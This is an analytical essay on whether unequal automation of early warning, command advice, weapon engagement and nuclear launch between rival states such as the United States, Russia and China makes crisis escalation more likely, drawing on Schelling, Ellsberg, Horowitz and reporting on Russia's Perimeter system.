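# Crisis stability when rival states automate military decisions to different degrees

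## What is crisis stability, and what does it mean for rivals to automate unequally?

Crisis stability, a concept from nuclear strategy, is the condition in which neither side in a crisis has reason to strike first out of fear that the other will. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building weapons that might destroy each other's forces before those forces could be used. Analysts now apply it to conventional war as well. Armed forces today automate part of the work of detecting attacks, choosing targets and firing weapons, some far more than others. The question is whether this difference between two rivals makes an unwanted war between them more likely, apart from any effect of automation itself.

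### Reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its classic form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first edition 1960). The paper starts with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects him of the same, so each has a reason to fire first in self-defence. Two states are in this position whenever a surprise attack would give the attacker an advantage, because each then has a motive to start a war that neither wants.

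Schelling asked whether such fears feed on each other. He first modeled two players who calculate their best move and both know how likely each is to attack by mistake or irrationally. Their fears do not build up. If either side's likelihood of attacking passes a certain threshold, both attack; otherwise both hold back. Fear spirals only when he assumes that the players react nervously instead of calculating, so that fear makes each side more likely to shoot and seeing that fear alarms the other. Automated military systems could behave either way. A program can keep a fixed threshold for firing, or it can raise its readiness each time the rival does.

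It is unclear how often real crises work this way. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) argues that Schelling and others based their ideas about surprise attack on a simplistic reading of the past. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) cite an article by Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". The rarity of such wars is little reassurance when the weapons are nuclear, but it means the theory rests on few cases.

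Second-strike capability removes the temptation to strike first. A state has it when its nuclear forces can still retaliate after an attack. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an attacker would struggle to find them all. A state with such forces loses little by waiting, so it can treat an alarm as possibly false. In his 1960 essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that survivable forces are also the main safeguard against accidents and false alarms, since their owner can respond with care.

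### Deterrence and arms races

A state deters a rival by making an attack look likely to bring the rival more harm than gain, whereas crisis stability depends on how much the rival fears being attacked first. Schelling illustrated the difference with gunfighters in the old American West. Either could kill the other, but the one who drew first was likely to live, so both had reason to draw even though they were equally armed. Similarly, two equally automated rivals are not necessarily safer than two unequal ones.

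States do not always want stability. Gavin points to a memo by Schelling that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of July 1961. Schelling recommended that any use of nuclear weapons should aim mainly to raise the risk facing the Soviet leadership, and only secondarily to destroy targets. A government that wants to frighten its rival may accept a less stable crisis to do so.

Arms-race stability means neither side feels driven to build more weapons because the other might. It can conflict with crisis stability, as Schelling's arithmetic shows. Suppose each missile an attacker fires has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and 100 surviving missiles are enough to punish the attack. Against a force of 200, the attacker must fire just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. In this simple case,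 larger arsenals on both sides leave less reason to strike first.

Many authors use "strategic stability" for the wider subject. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe it as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no incentive to escalate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) adds that war is still possible in a stable situation, but should come only if somebody chooses it.

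### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate war

An accidental war is one that starts from a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised act rather than a decision to fight. Horowitz and colleagues know of no such war. The nearest cases are accidents that made an existing conflict worse. On 24 August 1940, for example, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

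Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that crosses a line the actor did not know the rival had drawn. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command advanced into North Korea. Officials in Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China entered the war, which continued for more than two years. The advance was intentional and no equipment had failed, but Washington misjudged how Beijing would interpret it.

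Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is an example of deliberate war. The government in Moscow decided to fight.

The war that Schelling feared most fits none of these neatly. A state that strikes first because it expects an attack does decide to fight, but both it and its rival would have preferred peace. Schelling used "inadvertent war" for almost everything unintended, including mechanical failure, panic and mischief, while later authors separate accidents from misjudgments about a rival's red lines. Even with the later terms, one chain of events can contain several kinds. The political scientist James Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, gives the example of a third party that mounts a cyber operation under a false flag against a state's nuclear command systems. The victim mistakes it for the prelude to a rival's first strike and deliberately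 escalates.

Machines can play a part in any of these routes. A faulty sensor can cause an accident. A program that works as intended can cross a red line its designers didn't know about. A rival's fast, automated forces can frighten a government into attacking first, even if those forces never malfunction.

### What a state can automate

Automation includes more than what is now called artificial intelligence. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish older rule-based systems, which follow if-then instructions written by people, from machine learning, which finds patterns in data. Armed forces have used rule-based systems for decades, including in nuclear operations. Four functions matter most in a crisis.

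- **Early warning.** Satellites and radars feed computers that alert human operators to a possible missile attack. Automation here is old and heavy.
- **Advice to commanders.** Software can sort intelligence, predict a rival's moves or propose a response. Nathan Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, describes an American research concept for air warfare in which a battle-management program recommends courses of action and helps to direct both human and robotic pilots.
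- **Weapon engagement.** A machine can select a target and fire at it. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships can do this against incoming missiles, because the wait for a sailor's approval could cost the ship.
- **Nuclear launch.** This covers the decision to fire and the means of carrying it out. Retargeting can be automatic, and so can the transmission of an order, for instance by rockets that broadcast launch codes to missile silos. The Soviet Perimeter system, built to secure retaliation if the leadership died, went further than most.

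Early warning and launch are both part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to receive warning of an attack and to order and release its own nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the American general Jack Shanahan (2025) writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. He worries at least as much about software outside NC3. An image-recognition program or a language model that helps with a routine assessment may affect what a president is told in a crisis, and the president may not know that a machine was involved.

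### Who decides, and when

Human control is usually described by a person's place in the decision "loop". Leys takes three categories from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which defined them for weapons. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts and a person can only veto its actions. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the decision once the system is switched on.

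These labels describe formal authority, which can differ from practice. A supervisor with a veto may not understand the situation before the machine has finished acting. A person whose approval is required may defer to the machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, although humans made the final decision to fire. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, to be a factor. How much of a decision a person makes therefore depends on training, trust and decision time, the interval between a warning or provocation and the response to it.

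Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed, which can leave leaders only minutes to decide. Pre-delegation means giving subordinates or machines advance authority to fire under stated conditions. Humans can make the decision to fire in both cases. A president can order a launch on warning after a telephone call, and a submarine captain can hold pre-delegated authority. Both policies appeal to a government that fears an attack would destroy its forces or kill its leaders before it could respond. Horowitz argues that AI could make them more appealing if conventional fighting becomes so fast that leaders expect to lose before they have had time to think.

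### More automated at what?

The United States lets Phalanx fire at missiles without human approval, but its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, commits it to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Whether the country counts as highly automated therefore depends on which decisions one considers. In studies that Leys summarises, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, treats autonomy as a division of tasks between a person and a computer, which can differ even between parts of one mission and change during it.

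Calling one state "more automated" than another is meaningful only for a specific function. Suppose one state uses software to classify radar tracks but reserves every launch decision for its president, while its rival has people read the radar screens but has pre-delegated retaliation to a machine. The first is more automated in warning and the second in launch. A single combined score would hide which function each state has automated, which is what the other has to fear.

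The automation gap is the difference between two rivals in how much of a given military decision each leaves to machines. The gap can be partly imaginary, and governments plan according to what they believe about their rivals. Shanahan notes that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into nuclear command, or considering reducing human oversight, could be destabilising.

### Two comparisons in one question

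For any one function, a pair of rivals is both-human if neither automates the decision, mixed if one does, and both-automated if both do. Judging whether unequal automation is dangerous means comparing the mixed pair with an equal pair, which can be either both-human or both-automated. The invented figures below give the chance that a single crisis ends in an unwanted war.

| Invented case | Both-human pair | Mixed pair | Both-automated pair |
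|---|---|---|---|
| Each automated force adds some risk | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| The mismatch adds risk of its own | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Each automated force removes some risk | 3% | 2% | 1% |

In the top row, the mixed pair's risk is exactly halfway between that of the safer both-human pair and the more dangerous both-automated pair, so the gap itself adds no risk. In the middle row, the mixed pair is the most dangerous of the three, so the gap does add risk. An analyst who compared the mixed pair only with the both-human pair would see risk rise in both rows and could not tell that the gap contributed to the rise in only one of them.

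The practical advice also differs by row. In the top row, a state that still relies on people makes a crisis less stable by catching up with its automated rival. In the middle row, catching up helps, but the rival would help more by returning to human decisions. In the bottom row, catching up is simply a good idea. The two comparisons also match two different decisions. A state considering automating first is choosing between a both-human and a mixed pair, and a rival considering following is choosing between a mixed and a both-automated pair.

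Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate to adopt riskier forms of automation. When real rivals automate unequally, the more automated one may therefore also have the weaker arsenal, and that weakness might contribute more to a dangerous crisis than the automation does. The weakness is a problem for the stronger side too. Schelling suggested that the richer of two rivals might do well to pay for improvements in the other's alert system, since a rival with poor warning is insecure and prone to false alarms.

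Most writers on military AI ask whether more AI raises or lowers the risk of war, and do not make these comparisons. Horowitz summarizes the current debate as reasons why AI may or may not undermine strategic stability, and says that the evidence for an empirical answer does not yet exist. Johnson asks whether AI-enabled capabilities will increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, and Trinkunas and Lin ask a similar question about emerging technologies as a group. Horowitz and colleagues do mention inequality, remarking that if automation gives one side a marked conventional advantage, the weaker side may rely more heavily on nuclear weapons. But that point is about who would win a conventional war, and a lead in tanks or aircraft could have the same effect.

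Leys comes closer to addressing unequal automation. He complained in 2018 that research had largely ignored how autonomous weapons would change a crisis between two powers, and he wrote five scenarios in response. In one, a Russian air-defence battery with autonomous targeting shoots down a Turkish military jet, and the possibility of a malfunction gives the United States, Turkey's ally, a way to avoid retaliating. In another, an American autonomous aircraft and a Chinese autonomous air-defence system destroy each other, nobody can recover the records, and a war follows. The mixed encounter, with an autonomous system on only one side, ends more safely, but the scenarios also differ in the countries involved, the stakes and prior relations, so we cannot tell from them how much of the difference comes from the machines.

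## How far have the great powers automated, and why do they differ?

In late 2026, the great powers differ most clearly in how far they have automated nuclear launch. Russia's Perimeter system can pass a retaliation order to the country's missiles after its leaders are dead. The United States has traditionally prepared for the same situation by delegating authority to commanders. The gap is smaller or harder to see in other functions. Outsiders know least about China, where most of the evidence concerns what officials fear and invest in, not which systems are in service.

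### Early warning and advice to commanders

In both the American and Russian warning systems, computers process the sensor data and raise the alarm, but the two command systems depend on that alarm to different degrees. According to the research blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, could not rely on checking an alarm with two different types of sensor. Its planners therefore designed a command system that did not assume leaders would have time to decide before the first warheads landed.

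In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig (2026) argues that automating the assessment of warning data is more worrying than automating the final launch step. He adds that keeping a person in the loop may make no difference if that person follows the machine's assessment without question.

Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one, according to 2018 research that Horowitz and colleagues cite. They doubt that their sensors would detect a sudden strike by stealthy weapons. American officials worry mainly about false alarms. Two equally automated warning systems could therefore behave differently in a crisis, because the operators of one would rather accept more false alarms than miss an attack.

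Software that advises leaders is older than current AI. During the Cold War, the KGB developed VRYAN, a program to compare Soviet and American strength and warn Soviet leaders when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what Soviet leaders already believed, so the program's results reinforced the leaders' fears. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the leaders, many of whom had engineering backgrounds, may have found the program's numbers especially credible.

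Russia's current command centre, described in the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, began work in Moscow in December 2014. It combines information for conventional and nuclear operations, and Russia has invested in AI partly to analyse that information. China has invested heavily in similar tools, partly to help its troops recognise and respond to a disarming attack more quickly. These findings concern spending and its purpose, and date from 2019 or earlier.

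The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Nuclear uses have lower priority, though work continues on some, such as protecting NC3 against cyberattack. Conventional and nuclear uses may not stay separate in a crisis. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), shares Shanahan's worry that AI used for intelligence or targeting can shape how leaders interpret a warning.

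### Conventional weapons

The United States, Russia and China all have some weapons that can fire without approval for each shot, such as the Phalanx gun on American warships and similar guns on Russian and Chinese ones. Beyond these defensive systems, the most visible recent change is the American plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's twelfth combatant command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in September 2026, as Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*.

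The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for it to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

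The plan requires less automation than the name suggests. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable "unmanned" systems, a term that covers drones flown by remote control as well as drones that choose their own targets. The United States could therefore field more drones than Russia or China without leaving more of the decision to fire to machines.

### What Perimeter does

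Soviet planners began work on Perimeter in the 1970s. They feared a decapitation strike, an attack that kills the leadership and cuts its links to the nuclear forces so that nobody can order retaliation. According to the Kremlin opponent Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, the system entered service in January 1985. In the West it is better known as the Dead Hand. Podvig describes it as one of several channels for delivering a launch order, within a command system that works as follows:

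1. The early-warning system detects a nuclear attack.
2. The national leadership can then issue a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it enables command posts to transmit a launch order later.
3. The command posts wait for a launch order from the central command post.
4. If they lose contact with the leadership and have positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they can issue the order themselves.
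5. Perimeter's command missiles fly over the country and broadcast the order. Missiles that have survived in their silos launch automatically, without their crews going through the launch procedure.

People therefore make two decisions before the launch. Leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command, and officers in a protected command post decide whether to send the launch order. After that, the silo missiles need no human action.

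Accounts differ on some of these steps. In interviews that Horowitz and colleagues consulted, former Soviet officers said that leaders would activate the system during a crisis, possibly before any attack. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then monitor for nuclear explosions. If they detected one and no order to halt arrived within a set period of roughly 15 minutes to an hour, authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker. Two former officials said that the Soviet Union never deployed a dead-hand system, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but were vague about how much of it was automatic.

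### Can it fire without a person?

The main dispute is whether the officers at step 4 are still necessary. The Soviet authorities considered removing them. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memo that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. Leaders would have switched on the automatic mode when war seemed imminent and told the adversary. Podvig concludes from the memo that the system did not run in automatic mode at the time.

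Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter, has since written in a veterans' newspaper that Russia can retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky considers the difference enormous. An officer can hesitate or recheck the information in the automated mode, but once leaders have switched on the automatic mode, the launch can proceed without another human decision. Podvig replies that the capability already existed in the 1980s, and that it may hardly matter whether an officer turns a key after seeing a red light or the signal goes straight to the circuit.

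One past error supports Khodorkovsky's view. In the 1970s, the command centre of the Soviet missile forces sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. But those officers were serving in peacetime, so they had good reason to suspect a mistake. An officer in a sealed bunker who saw signs of nuclear explosions on the instruments and had no contact with Moscow would have much less reason to doubt the command. That officer is probably a weaker safeguard than a human assessing the original warning.

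The Danish outlet Danwatch investigated Perimeter with the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center in *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). The journalists examined Russian military orders for Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024, the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site. Podvig accepts that Russia upgraded the bunker, but says that a chronology of the military unit there proves that Russia never deactivated it. The purchases reveal little about whether a person has to approve the launch order.

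The United States also feared decapitation. The American nuclear expert Bruce Blair (1993) compared its solution to a doomsday machine too, but one with less equipment and with the power to launch spread among more people. US commanders had traditionally held authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, nearly the same conditions as at step 4. In 1993, then, both countries had pre-delegated the decision, and they differed mainly in how much machinery carried it out.

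The United States also had considerable automation. From 1968, once a person had started transmitting launch orders, an American network could continue the transmission even if the command centres were then destroyed. Both countries could reportedly retarget their missiles in about ten seconds. Horowitz and colleagues mention one difference that matters for accidents. After the Cold War, US missiles were reportedly aimed at the open ocean in peacetime, while a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would revert to its wartime target in the United States.

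### Poseidon and the B-21

Russia and the United States have also taken different positions on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. In March 2018, President Vladimir Putin confirmed that Russia was developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a massive nuclear warhead. The weapon, now called Poseidon, is a nuclear-powered torpedo for use against coastal targets or aircraft carrier groups. Putin presented it as a response to American missile defences. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that analysts still disagree about whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment.

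The United States has chosen to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber for nuclear missions, although early reports described the aircraft as "optionally manned". General Robin Rand, then the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly because the bomber would carry nuclear weapons. Removing the crew could have let the bomber stay in the air longer, where it is harder to destroy than on a runway. Pilots of the older B-2 have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. But an uncrewed bomber would have no pilot aboard to take control if its communications failed. In 2011 the United States lost a stealth drone that crashed in Iran.

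The contrast is less direct than it appears, because a bomber can go on patrol and return with its weapons, while a torpedo makes a one-way trip. So does an intercontinental missile, and nobody objects to missiles having no pilots. If Russia launched Poseidon only after deciding to strike, Poseidon would resemble a very slow missile. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York. It would be more like an uncrewed bomber if Russia stationed it off an enemy coast for months or years, which Horowitz considers possible in theory.

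It is also uncertain how autonomous Poseidon is. One Russian source has suggested that it could use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, while the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to use simple route planning because that is more reliable. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could select its own targets. A clearer sign of Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear patrols came in 2012, when an air force general said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s, though he was making a forecast rather than describing a programme.

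### How large is the gap, and who can check?

The table gives a rough judgment for each function, based on this evidence.

| Function | United States and Russia | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Both heavily automated; no clear gap | China reportedly less confident in its sensors; gap unknown |
| Advice to commanders | Both use or develop it; gap unknown | Both use or develop it; gap unknown |
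| Weapon engagement | Both have automatic defences; no reliable ranking | Both have automatic defences; no reliable ranking |
| Nuclear launch | Russia probably more automated, by an uncertain amount | No Chinese equivalent of Perimeter publicly known |

Many entries are uncertain because autonomy is hard to observe. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but Horowitz points out that nobody can directly see how much autonomy a system has. Danwatch needed more than two million procurement documents to trace the expansion of bunkers and bases, and Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the database. Some scholars avoid the factual question. Luba Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026) analyses Russian ideas about deterrence and states that it makes no empirical claims about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions.

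Russian writers discuss Perimeter in public, but their statements are weak evidence of how it works. Mikhail Khodarenok, a Russian colonel and military commentator, told the state news outlet Vesti that the system will set off Russia's nuclear forces if an enemy has struck and contact with the leadership is lost (Tyulyubaeva, 2026, *Expert Khodarenok explained the purpose of the Russian Perimeter system*). He was addressing adversaries who might hope to escape retaliation by paralysing the leadership. Russia benefits if they believe retaliation is certain, whether or not an officer still has to approve it. Like Podvig, the commentator Alexander Kazakov says that Perimeter has never been switched off (Belkin, 2026, *Expert Kazakov*).

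English-language readers know Chinese writing on this subject mostly through American analysts. Horowitz and colleagues cite Chinese military writings on gaining an information advantage and winning through scientific planning, and Chinese researchers expect both to depend on AI. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that this confidence in planning could make Chinese officials prone to automation bias. Their prediction about behaviour is based on military theory and needs evidence from exercises or operations.

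### Why would one state automate more than another?

Horowitz explains the difference mainly by how confident each state is in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from automating its nuclear forces and would still bear the risk of an accident, but one that fears losing its forces or leaders in a surprise attack may accept that risk to make retaliation more certain.

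Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secure state expects its retaliation to succeed after 95 of 100 surprise attacks, while a vulnerable state expects success after only 40. Automation can add at most 5 successes for the secure state, but up to 60 for the vulnerable one. If automation brings both states the same risk of an accidental launch, the vulnerable state has much more reason to accept that risk.

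Horowitz adds that Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers could stem from conventional weakness, which can make a state rely more on nuclear weapons. If so, an American lead in conventional automation could encourage Russia to automate more of its nuclear forces. Each side would then be ahead in the function that the other finds most threatening.

Horowitz's third factor is the type of government. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or join a coup. Automation would reduce the number of people a ruler must rely on for a launch. Horowitz thinks autocrats may at first resist giving power to machines for the same reason they resist giving it to people, but he expects distrust of their own forces to draw them towards automation over time.

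Zatsepina's work suggests another explanation, that states with different ideas of what deterrence is for may want different things from the same technology, even if they are equally confident in their forces. Russian doctrine treats deterrence as a continuous effort to influence an adversary in peace and war, by military and other means, and scholars often describe the Russian approach as more coercive than the Western one.

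### Do the three powers fit?

The United States mostly fits Horowitz's hypothesis. It has survivable submarines, keeps a crew in its nuclear bomber and gives nuclear AI a low priority. But by Blair's account, American leaders feared decapitation enough to delegate launch authority, and they gave it to commanders instead of machines. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate may therefore explain why a state delegates launch authority in advance, but not why it automates.

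Russia also seems to fit, since it has Perimeter and has pursued Poseidon. In *Russia has modernised the Perimeter nuclear retaliation system*, the Russian journalist Marina Esina (2026) reports that the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis interprets the work at Object 1335 as a sign that Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. Podvig disagrees. He sees no paranoia in the upgrade and regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal part of any nuclear force. Another possible explanation is that the Soviet Union had limited warning sensors, which gave its planners a reason to prepare to retaliate after an attack even if they trusted their missiles to survive.

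It is also doubtful whether Perimeter counts as the risky kind of automation. Former Soviet officers say it was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to use their weapons before losing them. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway can wait to see whether a warning is real. Perimeter could therefore make a false alarm less dangerous, but it could also make an error after the preliminary command more dangerous.

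The regime-type explanation does not fully fit Russia. An autocracy that distrusted its officers should have welcomed Belyakov's automatic mode, but the Soviet leadership left the final decision to officers in a bunker, at least at first. Khalin's statement may mean that Russia later moved towards automatic launch, but Russia could have such a mode without planning to use it.

China is the hardest case for the hypothesis. For decades it had a much smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia, and its officials doubted that they would detect an attack in time, so they should have been strongly tempted to automate. China's investment in faster warning and decision support is consistent with that. But there is no public sign of an automated launch system, and in 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. The lack of public evidence is not conclusive,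 because the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, which had been in service for years before Blair described it publicly.

These three cases also cannot separate Horowitz's explanations, because Russia and China are autocracies with more reason to worry about their ability to retaliate, while the United States is a democracy with less. India, a democracy with a smaller arsenal, would be a more informative comparison. A state with secure submarines that handed launch decisions to machines would count against the second-strike hypothesis, as would a vulnerable state that repeatedly rejected automation available to it. Changes within one country would be better evidence, since its government and military traditions would vary less. For example, the hypothesis implies that the United States would become more interested in automated launch if its submarines became easier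 to track. If it lost confidence in its submarines but kept its current policy, something else would have to explain its restraint.

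## Does a gap in decision speed push either side to strike first?

The main argument that unequal automation is worse than equal automation concerns speed. Software can sort sensor data, assign weapons to targets and pass on orders faster than a human staff, so the more automated of two rivals may have a shorter decision time. The argument has four steps:

1. The faster side expects to gain by moving first, because it can destroy some of the rival's forces before the rival responds.
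2. The slower side fears that it will lose its forces or its leaders before it can decide what to do.
3. To compensate, the slower side adopts launch on warning, pre-delegates authority to fire, or plans to strike early in a crisis.
4. Each side foresees how the other will reason, and so has more cause to expect an attack.

Whether these steps lead to war depends on how much a state gains by striking first and how bad it expects any war to be.

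### When does striking first pay?

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg calculated how likely a rival's attack must seem before striking first becomes the better choice. He was then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military.

Let P be a state's payoff from peace, F its payoff from striking first and S its payoff from being struck first. Let q be the chance, in its leaders' judgment, that the rival will attack. If the leaders strike, they get F. If they wait, they get P with probability 1 − q and S with probability q. Striking therefore pays when F > (1 − q)P + qS, which rearranges to:

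q > (P − F) / (P − S)

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 0, striking first −80 and being struck first −100. The threshold is then 80/100, so leaders would strike first only if they thought the other side was more than 80% likely to attack.

Now suppose one rival automates and can attack faster. If speed raises its F to −50, its threshold falls to 0.50. The slower rival would suffer more from this attack, so its S might fall to −120, which lowers its threshold to 80/120, or 0.67. Both sides now need less evidence of an attack before they strike, even though only one has changed its forces.

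Ellsberg gave a similar example. The United States was considering placing missiles in Europe that were unprotected, immobile and slow to launch. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so the missiles would add little to American retaliation, but they would add a lot to an American first strike. Deploying them would lower the critical risk for both countries.

Ellsberg also looked at how much better waiting is than striking, because leaders who see a wide margin will probably take more care to avoid accidents and hasty decisions. If each side in the example puts the chance of an attack at 10%, the margin is 70 points before anyone automates. After automation, it drops to 40 for the faster side but only to 68 for the slower one. The harm of being struck is weighted by its probability, so in a calm period the faster side's temptation to strike matters more than the slower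 side's fear of being struck. That fear becomes important once a crisis or an alarm makes an attack seem likely.

### Relative and absolute speed

If the slower side catches up, the result depends on whether a fast defence cancels out a fast attack. If it does, only relative speed matters, so equal automation returns F to −80, S to −100 and both thresholds to 0.80. If it does not, absolute speed matters. Each side has a faster attack and also faces one, so F is −50, S is −120 and both thresholds fall to about 0.42.

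| Illustrative thresholds | If only relative speed matters | If absolute speed matters |
|---|---|---|
| Both-human pair | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Mixed pair | 0.50 (faster), 0.67 (slower) | 0.50 (faster), 0.67 (slower) |
| Both-automated pair | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.42 and 0.42 |

The mixed pair has the same thresholds in both columns, so observing such a pair would not show which column is right. But a slower state that wants a more stable crisis should catch up if one column is right and hold back if the other is.

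In practice, a fast defence might cancel only part of the effect. With these numbers, if it cancels less than a quarter, the pair with both sides automated is the most dangerous, because both of its thresholds are below 0.50. If it cancels more than about 70%, the mixed pair is the most dangerous. In between, automating the slower side too makes that side more ready to strike and the other side less ready, so it is unclear which of these two pairs is more dangerous.

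The answer also depends on which function the two sides automate. Automated warning can give a state time to move its mobile missiles out of danger, which makes a rival's fast attack less useful. Software that finds a rival's missiles does not hide one's own, so if both states have it, each is better at attacking but no better at surviving an attack, as in the right-hand column.

A state may decide to catch up even if equal automation is more dangerous. In the example, catching up would improve its own F from −80 to −50, and it might not trust the rival to slow down. Leys makes the related point that a growing first-mover advantage gives states a reason to develop autonomous weapons first and ask strategic questions later.

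### What speed adds to a first strike

Missile flight time limits the advantage an attacker gains from deciding faster. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) says that a submarine-launched missile on a low, flattened path could cover 2,000 km in about 10 minutes. Automating the launch decision does not shorten that flight. In a planned surprise attack, the attacker's decision speed hardly matters anyway, because its government can spend weeks deciding and the victim's warning starts only at launch.

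Speed helps more against moving targets and in fighting that has already begun. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* says autonomous weapons are designed to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from minutes to seconds. Saving a few minutes could decide a fight between drones or warships, but it would matter much less in a nuclear attack on fixed silos.

The defender can also use automation to gain time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that software which recognises a launch sooner could give leaders longer to think. For example, if a missile takes 10 minutes to arrive and software confirms the attack in one minute instead of four, leaders have nine minutes left instead of six. They lose this extra time if the government uses the software to fire sooner.

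The strongest objection to the argument from speed is that secure second-strike forces leave little to gain from striking first. If the victim can still retaliate with full force, a state does almost as badly by striking first as by being struck. An F of −95 with an S of −100 gives a threshold of 0.95. Ellsberg therefore recommended replacing vulnerable weapons with submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles, which would help the United States retaliate without adding much to its ability to strike first. If such forces remain secure, even a large gap in decision speed should change the thresholds very little.

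A gap might still lead to war for other reasons. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation, models major powers confronting each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving a state's chances of winning, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. But a state that attacks for these reasons wants the war, so this is not a problem of crisis stability.

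### Could an AI lead permit a disarming strike?

A threshold of 0.50 is still high, because leaders would have to believe that a nuclear attack was as likely as not. With S at −100, the threshold would fall to 0.10 only if F rose to −10, which would require the attacker to destroy or intercept almost all of the victim's weapons.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible. The attacker would have to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survived. The attacker's leaders would also have to overcome their reluctance to kill millions of people. Pimpale thinks that cost, rather than any physical limit, has made such an attack infeasible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building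 military hardware by about a factor of ten.

In missile defence, for example, the defender loses a spending race if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cuts the cost of the leading state's interceptors to $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leading state can afford to build more interceptors than the rival can build missiles. Pimpale expects similar savings to pay for large networks of satellites and underwater drones that would track submarines and mobile launchers. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders less reluctant to attack.

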